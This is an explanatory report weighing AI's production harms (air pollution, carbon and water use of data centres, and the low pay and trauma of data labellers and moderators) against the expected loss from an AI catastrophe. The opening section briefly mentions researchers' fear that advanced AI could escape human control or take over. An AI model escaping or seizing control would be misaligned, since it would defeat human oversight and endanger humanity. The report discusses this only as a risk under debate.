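# Comparing the harms of producing AI with the risk of AI catastrophe by expected value

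## What does the claim compare, and who makes it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) rely on workers to label the text, images and video that AI systems learn from. Many of these data workers earn little, and some develop trauma from looking at violent or sexual material all day. The systems run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. The power stations that supply them emit carbon dioxide and pollute the air. *Production harms* are the harms done in making and running AI systems. In this report, the term covers harms to data workers and harms from energy use, pollution and water use. It excludes harms from what the systems do, such as screening job applicants unfairly or producing faked videos.

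An *AI catastrophe* is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity. Some researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, or that someone could use AI to design a weapon such as an engineered virus. Many of them use the term *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so the case for worrying about them depends on probabilities.

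A common argument grants that production harms are real and holds that catastrophe matters far more. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Production harms are real.
2. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
3. The loss in a catastrophe would be vast.
4. People should rank harms by their expected loss.
5. Therefore an AI catastrophe outweighs production harms.

The first three premises are matters of fact or estimate, while premise 4 is a moral rule that no measurement can confirm. The argument is also incomplete, because premise 1 doesn't give the size of the production harms, and multiplying a "not negligible" probability by a "vast" loss gives no particular number. The conclusion follows only if someone supplies figures for both sides and the expected loss from catastrophe is larger.

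### Expected loss and its units

Expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its loss, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose a valley has an old dam and a dangerous road. Each year the dam has a 1% chance of bursting, which would kill 1,000 people, and the road kills 5 people every year. The dam's expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 deaths a year, twice that of the road. But in 99 years out of 100 the dam kills nobody, and a council that looked only at its records of past deaths would see no problem with it. People who worry about AI catastrophe think the world is in roughly that council's position.

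The valley comparison is easy because both sides are measured in deaths. Production harms include tonnes of carbon dioxide, litres of water, missing wages and psychological injury, so adding them up requires common units. Economists and health researchers use three that are relevant here.

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure used in US policy. The figure is not meant as the price of a particular person's life.

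The *social cost of carbon* is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate present value by discounting damage in later years, so the figure depends a good deal on the discount rate they choose. Multiplying the social cost of carbon by a data centre's emissions in tonnes gives the damage from those emissions in dollars.

A *disability-adjusted life year* is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or illness weighted by its severity. A worker who lives for two years with a disorder weighted 0.3 loses 0.6 of these years, and one who dies 40 years early loses 40. This is the natural unit for trauma among data workers, but it doesn't cover their low pay, which one would count in dollars, or an affront to their dignity.

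Production harms are in one respect convenient to compare in these units, because governments already put prices on carbon and on deaths from air pollution. There is no accepted price for discrimination by an algorithm, the present harm that people most often compare with catastrophe.

### Three things the conclusion can mean

"Catastrophe outweighs production harms" may mean that the total expected loss from catastrophe is larger than the total loss from production harms. Because figures are missing, the premises directly support only this reading.

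It may instead be a claim about effort, that the next dollar or hour does more good if spent on preventing catastrophe. Economists call this the *marginal value* of the spending, and it isn't always highest for the problem with the largest expected harm. Suppose repairing the dam costs $500 million and removes its 10 expected deaths a year, while a crash barrier on the road costs $20 million and saves 2 lives a year. The dam is the larger problem, but each dollar spent on the barrier saves five times as many lives. The claim about effort depends on how far money or work can lower the probability of catastrophe, and none of the five lines above includes that information.

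Another claim is that it is acceptable to neglect production harms because catastrophe would be so much worse. The valley example doesn't support this. Five people a year still die on the road, whatever the state of the dam. If a haulage firm causes those deaths by overloading its lorries, it owes the victims something regardless of the danger from the dam. Similarly, the size of another risk doesn't change what an AI company owes the labellers it underpays, and it can raise their wages without taking money from anyone's work on catastrophe.

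People shift from either of these claims to the other. When someone makes the claim about totals, a listener may take it as the claim about neglect, sometimes with good reason.

### Who makes the comparison

The dispute is between two research communities. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and its usual concerns include discrimination, the mistreatment of workers and environmental damage. AI safety, or alignment, took up older problems about controlling machines, and many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe how the dispute sharpened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful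 technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but ethics researchers objected that it left out harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues treat the two camps as stereotypes and say that they overlap and share a good deal of common ground.

The best-known statements by proponents come from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him as believing that the replacement of humans by smarter machines is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In the same sentence, Hinton added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He also told Reuters that climate change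 was a huge risk he did not want to devalue, but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton attached no probability to either remark. Both seem to be claims about totals, and each time he also rejected the claim about neglect. He told PBS that he also focused on the risk of superintelligent AI taking control because many other people were already talking about bias and discrimination. That reason sounds more like a division of labour than a ranking of the two concerns.

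80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism, published a fuller statement of the claim in February 2026, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which does use expected value. The article defines the expected value of an action as the sum of its possible good and bad consequences, weighted by their probability. It rates the expected value of working on the problem as high because so much could be lost and it does not regard the chance of disaster as especially small. This is a claim about effort, and the article supports it by estimating that perhaps a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, about as many as a single conservation charity employs. It also calls the dangers of current AI "real and serious" and calls for lots of people to work on them.

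The dangers it lists are the sexual exploitation of children and harm to teenagers through chatbots, bias, the use of copyrighted work without permission, and fraud. It does not list harm to data workers or the environment. Hinton's comparison was also with bias and discrimination. Statements by proponents that compare catastrophe with production harms in particular are hard to find, and the closest ones concern climate change in general. For example, 80,000 Hours explains in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that it looked for the biggest and most neglected existential risks and found climate change extremely damaging but unlikely to end civilisation. The five-line argument therefore applies to labellers and data centres a comparison that its best-known advocates have made about other harms. This extension is fair, since premises 2 to 4 don't specify which present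 harm is compared with catastrophe, but it shouldn't be attributed to Hinton.

Andy Masley, a blogger who shares effective altruists' worries about advanced AI, comes closest to the subject, but he disputes the size of the production harms rather than arguing that the risk of catastrophe outweighs them. In 2026 he argued that the public is badly mistaken about how data centres affect the places around them. He also suspects, though he repeatedly says he is unsure, that anger at data centres could use up public attention that might otherwise go to regulating the most powerful AI models. Critics of the safety community have long made the reverse complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms like those of data centres.

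Something like the claim about neglect does circulate within AI safety. Bristow and colleagues report a worry there that working only on the harms that ethics researchers study might amount to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which would imply that nobody should spend time on those harms if a catastrophe is coming. But the worry appears in their sketch of each camp's objections to the other, which they present as a caricature in order to criticize it.

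### The argument as its critics state it

The bluntest versions of the argument come from people who reject it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems. In their account of the pessimists' view, the possibility of extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", because even a 1% chance of affecting the future, multiplied by virtually infinite future generations, outweighs any consequence confined to the present. On this reasoning, they write, any merely present concern, such as respect for human rights, can be dismissed as unimportant. Unlike most proponents, they also mention production harms, citing energy, water and the conditions of workers who train AI.

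In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because damnation would be infinitely bad. Once someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and the debate ends without anyone asking how likely extinction is. This matters a great deal to them because they think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely.

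These versions differ from what 80,000 Hours wrote. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero gives the same result, whereas the charity's argument relies on the probability being fairly high. The argument also doesn't need to count future generations, since a 1% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, a finite number that can be compared with an estimate of production harms. The critics did not invent the appeal to the future, however. Müller and Spielkamp cite an academic defence of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, and 80,000 Hours gives the loss of all future generations as a reason for its interest in existential risk. People use both forms of the argument, and an objection to the infinite form may not apply to the finite one.

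### The complaint that extinction makes present harms look trivial

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, object to the comparison because talk of annihilation draws attention away from current threats, "making them appear trifling", and leads people to ask why anyone should care about a biased algorithm when the species is at stake. They reply that a harm can be serious even if it falls far short of wiping out humanity. Most of their examples are harms from what AI systems do rather than from producing them, but they include labour exploitation.

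An exchange from 2023 is an example. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's harms to marginalised people, had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper. Asked about her on CNN, Hinton said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. When Fast Company put this to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, she found it stunning that someone would say so about harms that already fall on the people with the least power. Hinton's remark may well be right as a claim about total harm. But he made it in reply to a question about a colleague who had lost her job, so it is easy to see why Whittaker heard a dismissal.

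Other critics suspect a motive. Bioneers' *The True Cost of AI*, a piece on AI's water and energy use, says the technology industry finds speculation about AI's future power more convenient than scrutiny of its present effects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this kind of objection the Distraction Argument. It holds that talk of existential risk draws effort away from current harms by feeding hype, letting technology executives dominate policy debates and turning lawmakers towards the future. They judge it largely unsupported by the evidence so far (one of them works at the Future of Life Institute). But the Distraction Argument is a causal claim about where attention goes, so it could be false even if Jecker and colleagues are right that the comparison makes people take present harms less seriously than they should.

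Müller and Spielkamp take the complaint further than anyone else discussed here. They argue that premise 4 itself is at fault, because anyone using a method that assigns overwhelming value to preventing extinction can never treat a present harm as comparably important, however well people behave towards each other. They are right about anyone who treats expected loss as the only rule. 80,000 Hours, at least on paper, treats expected value as one framework among others and says common sense should temper the estimates. But it doesn't say how much to temper them, or when a duty to an underpaid labeller should still hold despite a very large expected loss.

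## How much damage does AI's use of energy and water do?

In 2025, the electricity that AI systems used worldwide probably did between $8 billion and $22 billion of damage to the climate and people's health. The range is rough because no large technology company publishes energy figures for AI alone. Researchers estimate the damage from data centres as a whole and then, with a good deal of guessing, AI's share of it. The range also depends on a high carbon price. Using a lower price that the US government published in 2021 would cut the estimates by half or more.

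### From electricity to dollars

The most detailed estimate in dollars covers the United States. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses a commercial database of about 2,800 operating data centres to estimate the damage from their electricity use. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

He first estimated each site's electricity use. He took the power of the computing equipment, added the site's overhead for cooling and other needs, and multiplied the total by the 8,760 hours in a year and then by 55%, since a data centre seldom draws all the power it could. A site with 100 megawatts of equipment and an overhead of 20% would use 100 × 1.2 × 8,760 × 0.55, or about 578,000 megawatt-hours a year. Together, the sites used 251 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours), between 5% and 6% of US generation.

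Muller calculated emissions from electricity use by region, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) division of the grid. For each region, he divided the total emissions of all power stations by the total electricity generated, including wind and nuclear. He then multiplied this average rate by the megawatt-hours each data centre in the region used.

For air pollution he used AP4, a computer model that predicts how emissions change the level of fine particles in each US county. These particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Some come straight from a chimney, and others form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide. For each age group in each county, the model calculates

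extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM2.5)).

Here ΔPM2.5 is the rise in the particle level, and β measures how steeply deaths rise with it, based on a long-running American Cancer Society study. Muller valued each death at $10 million. He left out illness, partly because deaths made up the vast majority of the damage in earlier research and partly to avoid counting the same person twice, once for an emergency room visit and again for their death.

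The carbon damage is the number of tons emitted multiplied by $190. The total for 2025 came to $24.6 billion, or about $100 per megawatt-hour, so the imaginary site above would do about $58 million of damage a year. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour exceeds the average price businesses there pay for electricity.

Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of the total, roughly 80%, and air pollution for the other $4.6 billion. In *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, Bove (2026) misreads the whole $25 billion as health costs, when most of it is Muller's valuation of future climate damage.

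Muller gives a range of $10 billion to $33 billion, which he got by changing one assumption at a time. With carbon priced at $50 a ton, the 2021 figure, the estimate falls by 60% to $9.9 billion. It rises to $33.6 billion if data centres run at 75% of capacity instead of 55%, and to $30.7 billion if deaths increase more steeply with particle pollution. The range isn't a confidence interval, and combining the two higher assumptions would exceed it, at about $42 billion.

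### How much of it belongs to AI

Muller attributes 38 TWh of energy use and $3.7 billion of the damage to AI. He calculated these figures by applying to his totals an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15% of the energy data centres use. He did not examine what the computers in his database were doing. He calls the calculation provisional and says that a precise figure is not yet possible.

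The 15% doesn't fit his data very well. His database includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use a fifth of the electricity and do about $5.2 billion of the damage. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) reports that the IEA's 15% is for 2024 and excludes cryptocurrency. Excluding the mines, 15% of the damage is $2.9 billion.

But AI's share has probably grown since 2024. De Vries-Gao estimates from the industry's capacity to make AI hardware that AI systems could have been drawing 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025, almost half of the average for all data centres in 2024. If AI caused half of Muller's total without the mines, its damage would be nearly $10 billion. Half is likely too high for 2025 as a whole, because it compares AI's demand at the end of that year with all data centres' demand a year earlier. A range of $3 billion to $10 billion for AI in the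 US therefore seems safer than the single figure of $3.7 billion.

### How many people the air pollution kills

If each death is valued at $10 million, Muller's estimate of $4.6 billion in annual air-pollution damage from all US data centres corresponds to about 460 deaths a year. Two other teams have estimated deaths for 2023, when the industry was smaller.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) became known for the forecast in its first version that US data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030, at a cost of more than $20 billion. The latest version, from 2026, is heavily revised. It estimates 433 deaths in 2023 (with a range of 320 to 546) and a health cost of $6.7 billion. For 2028 it projects 705 deaths and $11.7 billion if data centres grow slowly, and 1,262 deaths and $20.9 billion if they grow fast, which is close to the original forecast but two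 years earlier.

The paper's first version put the cost at double that of coal-based steelmaking in the US. The revision adds that data centres caused only about 1.3% of the health damage from burning fuel in power stations, industry and buildings in 2023, and the researchers call the national burden relatively low.

Han and colleagues use a method similar to Muller's, with a screening model from the EPA in place of AP4, but they also count illness and the emissions from diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. The generators account for 32 of the 433 deaths, assuming they emit a tenth of what their permits allow. The health cost is about $15 million per death, which is why Han and colleagues get a larger sum than Muller from a similar number of deaths. They describe their results as a first-order approximation because the EPA's baseline emissions reflect the regulations of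 May 2018.

*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates a higher total of 650 deaths, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone.

| Estimate | Year | How emissions are assigned | Deaths a year, all US data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | 2025 | Average of the regional grid | About 460 |
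| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Average of the grid, plus backup generators | 433 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Simulation of which plants meet the demand | 650 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice between average and marginal emission rates. Suppose a region gets 60 TWh a year from nuclear and wind and 40 TWh from gas, and gas emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. New data centres add 10 TWh of demand. The nuclear plants and wind turbines are already producing all they can, so gas plants supply the extra power and emit another 4 million tonnes, which is the marginal figure. Under the averaging method, the region's total emissions, now 20 million tonnes, are spread over all 110 TWh, and the data centres' share is 1.8 million tonnes. The gap would be wider if an old coal plant had supplied the extra power.

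The average rate assigns data centres a proportional share of the grid's pollution. A comparison of expected losses needs the marginal rate, which counts only the pollution that would not have happened without them. Muller uses average rates, arguing that data centres draw power steadily and that plants which run all the time meet most steady demand. Chen and colleagues instead simulated how the power system responds to the extra demand, and found the largest effects in the Midwest, where coal plants supply some of the added electricity.

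Their estimate of 650 deaths is about 60% higher than the 401 that Han and colleagues attribute to grid electricity in the same year. Marginal rates explain only part of the difference, because the two teams also model air chemistry differently. If Muller's estimate of air-pollution damage were too low by the same proportion, correcting it would add less than $3 billion to his $24.6 billion total.

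Neither rate is quite right over several years, because new demand also affects which plants companies build or close. In the first version of their paper, Han and colleagues pointed to Virginia's main utility, which plans to keep about 2,100 megawatts of coal capacity until 2039 and add 5,900 megawatts of gas, citing demand from AI data centres.

Masley, the blogger who disputes the size of production harms, has published the most detailed criticism of the paper by Han and colleagues. He thinks the paper can easily leave readers believing that the national harm is much worse than it is. By the figures he uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so even 650 deaths would be less than 1% of that. He doesn't expect data centres to become a significant national air-quality problem in the near future, though he thinks they can do serious harm locally. His point about proportion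 is fair, but it doesn't change the estimate of deaths. If AI accounts for 15% to 50% of data-centre electricity, these studies imply that air pollution from AI kills very roughly 70 to 330 people a year in the US.

### AI's carbon emissions worldwide

De Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems worldwide caused 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. The systems drew about 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and, on his estimate, up to 23 gigawatts a year later. At those rates, they would use 82 to 201 TWh in a year. He multiplied that range by 396 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average for data centres worldwide implied by the IEA's figures.

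At $190 a tonne, the damage is $6.2 billion to $15.1 billion. At $50 a tonne, it would be $1.6 billion to $4.0 billion. The lower figure for emissions would be right if AI's demand for power had not grown during 2025, and the higher one if demand had been at its December level all year. Actual emissions should be between the two if both estimates of power are sound.

The figure of 396 grams is also uncertain. The reports of large American technology companies imply 320 to 350 grams, while those of the Chinese companies imply 640 for Baidu and 570 for Tencent. These figures, like Muller's, are based on the electricity that local grids supply and don't count renewable energy that companies pay for elsewhere. If those payments lead to wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, the true damage is lower.

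None of these researchers estimated deaths from air pollution outside the US. In the US, the damage from grid electricity is about $18 per megawatt-hour in Muller's paper and $35 in Han and colleagues' paper. Applying those rates to AI's electricity use worldwide adds $1.5 billion to $7 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion to $22 billion. The addition may well be too small, because the same data centre would probably kill more people in a country with a denser population or weaker air-quality standards, as Han and colleagues point out.

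The IEA estimates that all the world's data centres caused about 182 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. Attributing all of these emissions to AI gives an upper bound of about $35 billion in climate damage.

### Why water has no single price

De Vries-Gao estimates that AI consumed between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres of water in 2025. Consumption here means water that people can't reuse, mostly because it evaporates. VU Amsterdam's summary of his study, *AI’s hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), likens this to all the bottled water people drink worldwide in a year.

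Power stations usually use much more water to generate electricity for data centres (indirect use) than the data centres use for cooling (direct use). Meta, the only company in de Vries-Gao's survey to report both, consumed about 0.17 litres per kilowatt-hour directly and 3.9 litres indirectly.

The water estimate is less certain than the carbon estimate. Generating a kilowatt-hour can take less than a litre of water or thousands of litres, depending on the technology and the place. The IEA estimated that all data centres consumed 560 billion litres in 2023, which is less than de Vries-Gao's upper estimate for AI alone. He thinks the IEA's figure for indirect use is too low by a factor of three or four.

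Muller estimates the harm from carbon by multiplying the amount emitted by a price. This would not work for water, even with a perfect count of litres, because the harm from using a litre depends on who goes without it. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, since it mixes into the atmosphere. But a power station that evaporates water from a full river in a wet winter may harm nobody, while a data centre that draws on a shrinking aquifer during a drought may leave less for nearby farms and households. Water bills are a poor guide to this harm because they mostly cover pipes and treatment and seldom rise when water becomes scarce.

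At an illustrative price of $1 per cubic metre (1,000 litres), the water AI consumes would be worth $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion. At a worldwide average of about $10, it would be worth $3 billion to $8 billion. Local shortages could be serious without changing the global total much.

### What the totals leave out

Muller and de Vries-Gao both count only the running of data centres, not the manufacture of their equipment. De Vries-Gao notes that manufacture and other embodied emissions make up 23% of the carbon footprint of information technology, and that the share is smaller for data centres because they use so much electricity. If these emissions make up no more than 23% of AI's carbon footprint, including them would raise the carbon damage by at most 30%.

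Chip factories also pollute the air around them. Han and colleagues estimate that one in Chandler, Arizona causes $26 million to $39 million in health damage a year, and that the same factory would cause $94 million to $156 million a year if it were in Licking County, Ohio. They exclude this example from their national totals. None of the studies puts a dollar value on the harm from mining metals for the hardware.

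Some data centres generate their own power, which estimates based on the regional grid leave out. Bove reports a study, commissioned by a regional non-profit, of one site in northern Virginia that does this. The study estimated the health damage at $53 million to $99 million a year, or 1% to 2% of Muller's estimate of the damage from air pollution for all 2,800 sites. Masley's main example of local harm is Colossus, a data centre in South Memphis where Elon Musk's xAI ran dozens of gas turbines near residential areas that already had badly polluted air.

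The totals exclude noise and higher electricity bills. Bove cites a Bloomberg report that bills near data centres in northern Virginia have gone up by more than 250%, but he notes that the cost of an ageing grid was rising before the AI boom, so data centres can't be responsible for all of the increase. Although higher bills are a real loss to households, part of the money goes to the owners of power stations, so adding the full increase to the damage would overstate the loss to society.

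### How fast the damage may grow

Muller estimates that the data centres companies were planning in late 2025 would use another 210 TWh a year and cause $20.8 billion of damage, an increase of up to 85% in the near term. Virginia would account for almost $7 billion of that damage. He warns that planned capacity is uncertain. Han and colleagues' two scenarios imply that health costs will rise by 75% or 213% between 2023 and 2028.

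These forecasts cover data centres of every kind, and AI is growing faster than the rest. De Vries-Gao's figures for AI's power use rose by a factor of about 2.4 in a single year. If power use rose by that factor again and the grid became no cleaner, the annual carbon damage would reach about $37 billion at his upper estimate.

How clean the grid becomes depends partly on policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) argues that policies to decarbonise US electricity could meet the growing demand and save $1.6 trillion in climate and health costs over a decade. The estimate comes from an advocacy group and covers the whole power sector, so it can't be used to measure the damage from data centres.

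Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, points out that data centres emit little compared with agriculture or industry, but their emissions still make any fixed climate target harder to reach. The same point applies to these forecasts.

### Who bears the damage

Most of the damage, measured in dollars, comes from greenhouse gases, so most of it will fall on people outside the US and on children and people not yet born. Very little will fall within the state that hosts the data centre.

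Air pollution does its harm sooner and closer to its source, though often not near the data centres themselves. Chen and colleagues found that the places with the most data-centre demand were not the places with the most deaths, because electricity crosses state lines and wind carries the pollution further. Muller finds the largest total damage in dollars in big cities, because so many people live there. Per household, several counties in West Virginia are among the worst affected, according to Han and colleagues, in part because coal plants there supply data centres in Virginia. The average American household bore about $47 of health damage in 2023, and households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times as much.

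Masley notes that the two northern Virginia counties with the most data centres collect about $1.2 billion a year in local tax revenue from them, while much of the pollution from the data centres' backup generators drifts to other states, which don't receive that revenue.

Companies can reduce the health damage somewhat by choosing where to run their computing. Han and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Oregon would do about $0.23 million of health damage, compared with $2.5 million in Iowa. In their simulation based on one company's US data centres, moving work between sites cut the health damage by about a quarter and slightly reduced energy costs and carbon emissions. The simulation let every site take on up to one and a half times its usual load, which may be more than real data centres could manage.

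Evidence about race and poverty is thinner. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* finds that, among neighbourhoods within a mile of a data centre, those with a larger share of people of colour tend to have dirtier air. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* cites a report by the Kapor Foundation, which campaigns for racial equity in technology, that accuses developers of choosing vulnerable communities as "sacrifice zones". A correlation between race and air quality can't show that developers chose places because of who lived there. Nor can it show that data centres made the air dirty, since many of these neighbourhoods had motorways and factories long before the data centres were built. But any pollution from a data centre adds to what people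 there already breathe.

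## How much harm is done to the people who label data for AI?

Any total for the harm to people who label data for AI is much rougher than the totals for carbon or air pollution from AI's energy use. Those totals start from the recorded sizes of data centres, but nobody keeps a comparable record of labellers, and most of the medical evidence concerns a related job, moderating social media. On round-number assumptions, a workforce of a million would lose about 250,000 years of healthy life, but other assumptions give a few thousand years or a few million.

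### What the workers do

The software in a self-driving car learns to recognise pedestrians from pictures in which workers have outlined them. In *Versteckte Kosten von KI*, a German interview, the Kenyan former labeller Joan Kinyua describes sorting street scenes all day so that cars could tell a cat from a plastic bag. Other workers transcribe speech or mark the sentiment of a sentence. Once developers have trained a chatbot, workers compare its answers to the same question and rate them for accuracy, tone and possible harm, and the developers use the ratings to adjust the model.

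Some of the material is violent or sexual, because developers use labelled examples of it to train safety filters. Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to make ChatGPT safer. In Rojas's investigation for the news agency AFP, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes how labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds in crime-scene photographs and outline them. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). He had a second job writing sexual messages to strangers as the human behind AI sex bots, so labelling may not have been the only cause.

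Technology companies contract out most data labelling. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, has counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes two main arrangements. Online platforms such as Appen and Remotasks pay workers by the task and treat them as independent contractors, so they have few of the legal protections that employees have. Outsourcing firms such as Sama put workers in offices under supervisors, mostly on short contracts. Software tracks these office workers' speed, accuracy and idle time. Bonuses can make up 50% to 70% of their pay, and they may lose them if they miss a target.

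Either arrangement can leave people waiting without income. In *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026), moderators in Nairobi describe months "on the bench", when the firm suspended their pay but kept them on call.

### What they earn

Pay varies widely. GIZ reports $1.50 to $2 an hour for some workers in poorer countries. Contractors in the United States working on ChatGPT earned about $15 an hour, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the International Labour Organization's 2021 averages of $3.30 an hour for data workers and $7.60 for freelancers on online platforms. At the high end, Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, offers experts in subjects such as biology $30 to $50 an hour.

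*Life After Meta* (WageIndicator Foundation, 2026) presents preliminary results from 57 respondents to a survey in Kenya by the foundation and the Data Labelers Association. In the previous month, the men had earned an average of about $200 from their main employer or platform, and the women about $170. When pay was adjusted for hours, 72% of the men and 94% of the women earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men and no women earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, which covers the cost of living plus the costs of being self-employed, such as internet access and insurance. The women also spent an average of 20 unpaid hours a month on activities such as training and looking for tasks.

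A survey of 57 volunteers can't represent Kenya's data workers, and this one ran while Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, which WageIndicator partly attributes to the layoffs. The survey's wage comparison is more useful because it shows how a company can truthfully say it pays above the legal minimum while its workers can't cover their living costs.

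Scale AI told Rojas that its rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates, and that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task, and provides mental-health resources and a hotline. It declined to discuss lawsuits in which American workers accuse it of withholding pay and exposing them to traumatic content. Anthropic said it requires labellers to get at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair pay and safety for its subcontractors. Google said that its subcontractor GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions there, though Google also audits its suppliers. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment on their relationships with Scale AI.

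These replies describe policies but don't show how often subcontractors follow them. Accounts of Sama conflict more directly. A World Bank note credits the firm with paying a living wage and offering health insurance. But according to court records that Odongo (2026) examined for the Kenyan newspaper The Standard in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, its moderators earned about $2.20 an hour. Sama did not answer the newspaper's questions.

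### What clinical studies have found

The best survey of mental health covers social media moderators, who decide whether posts break the rules. In *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. Respondents completed the CORE-10, ten questions about distress over the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicates severe distress.

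The average was 21.9, compared with 9.9 in the general population, and 55% of respondents were in the top two categories. On a second questionnaire, about well-being, 52% scored in the range that suggests clinical depression. Both results are very bad, though neither questionnaire is a diagnosis.

Among former Meta moderators, 78% were in the top two categories. The paper gives 47% for TikTok, but its counts show that this figure covers only former moderators. Including current moderators lowers it to 30 out of 78, or 38%.

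Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups of moderators, who helped distribute flyers, and paid $15 per completed survey. People in distress may have been more eager to take part, or some may have been too unwell to do so. About 62% of respondents had left the job. The researchers excluded current Meta moderators because they feared that taking part would expose those workers to scrutiny from their employer. The rate among all African moderators could therefore be well below the 55% found in this sample.

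An earlier survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas found an average score of 10.7 on the same scale, close to that of the general population. The two groups may differ in ways that neither survey measured, but the gap suggests that moderation doesn't inevitably make people ill. The African moderators described expired work permits that kept them from visiting home, counsellors who told managers what they had heard in confidence, and pay too low to cover an outside therapist.

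In a statistical model of the African responses, exposure to harmful content several times a day, compared with rare exposure, was also associated with about 5.4 more points of distress, half the gap between the two surveys. The model may understate the effect because it also adjusts for the use of drugs and medication, which is probably in part a result of exposure. Former moderators with another job scored 4.1 points lower than those without one. Unemployment may add to distress, or distress may make it harder to find work.

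The most severe findings come from a lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed PTSD, anxiety disorder and depression in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama. According to Odongo, 81% of those Kanyanya evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause.

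These moderators were suing Meta and Sama, and the reports were evidence for their case. Almost 190 people are now seeking 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. The diagnoses are good evidence that the job can cause lasting illness. But people with severe symptoms have more reason to join such a case than people who left the job unharmed, so the diagnoses don't show what share of moderators become ill.

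### How much of the moderators' harm belongs to AI

The harms of producing AI should include only harm that would not have happened without AI. Facebook would need people to review reported posts even if nobody were training AI models, though their decisions also become training data for automated moderation, as Abdelkadir and colleagues note. AI production therefore probably accounts for a small part of the harm to these reviewers, but it accounts for nearly all of the harm to the workers who labelled abuse for ChatGPT.

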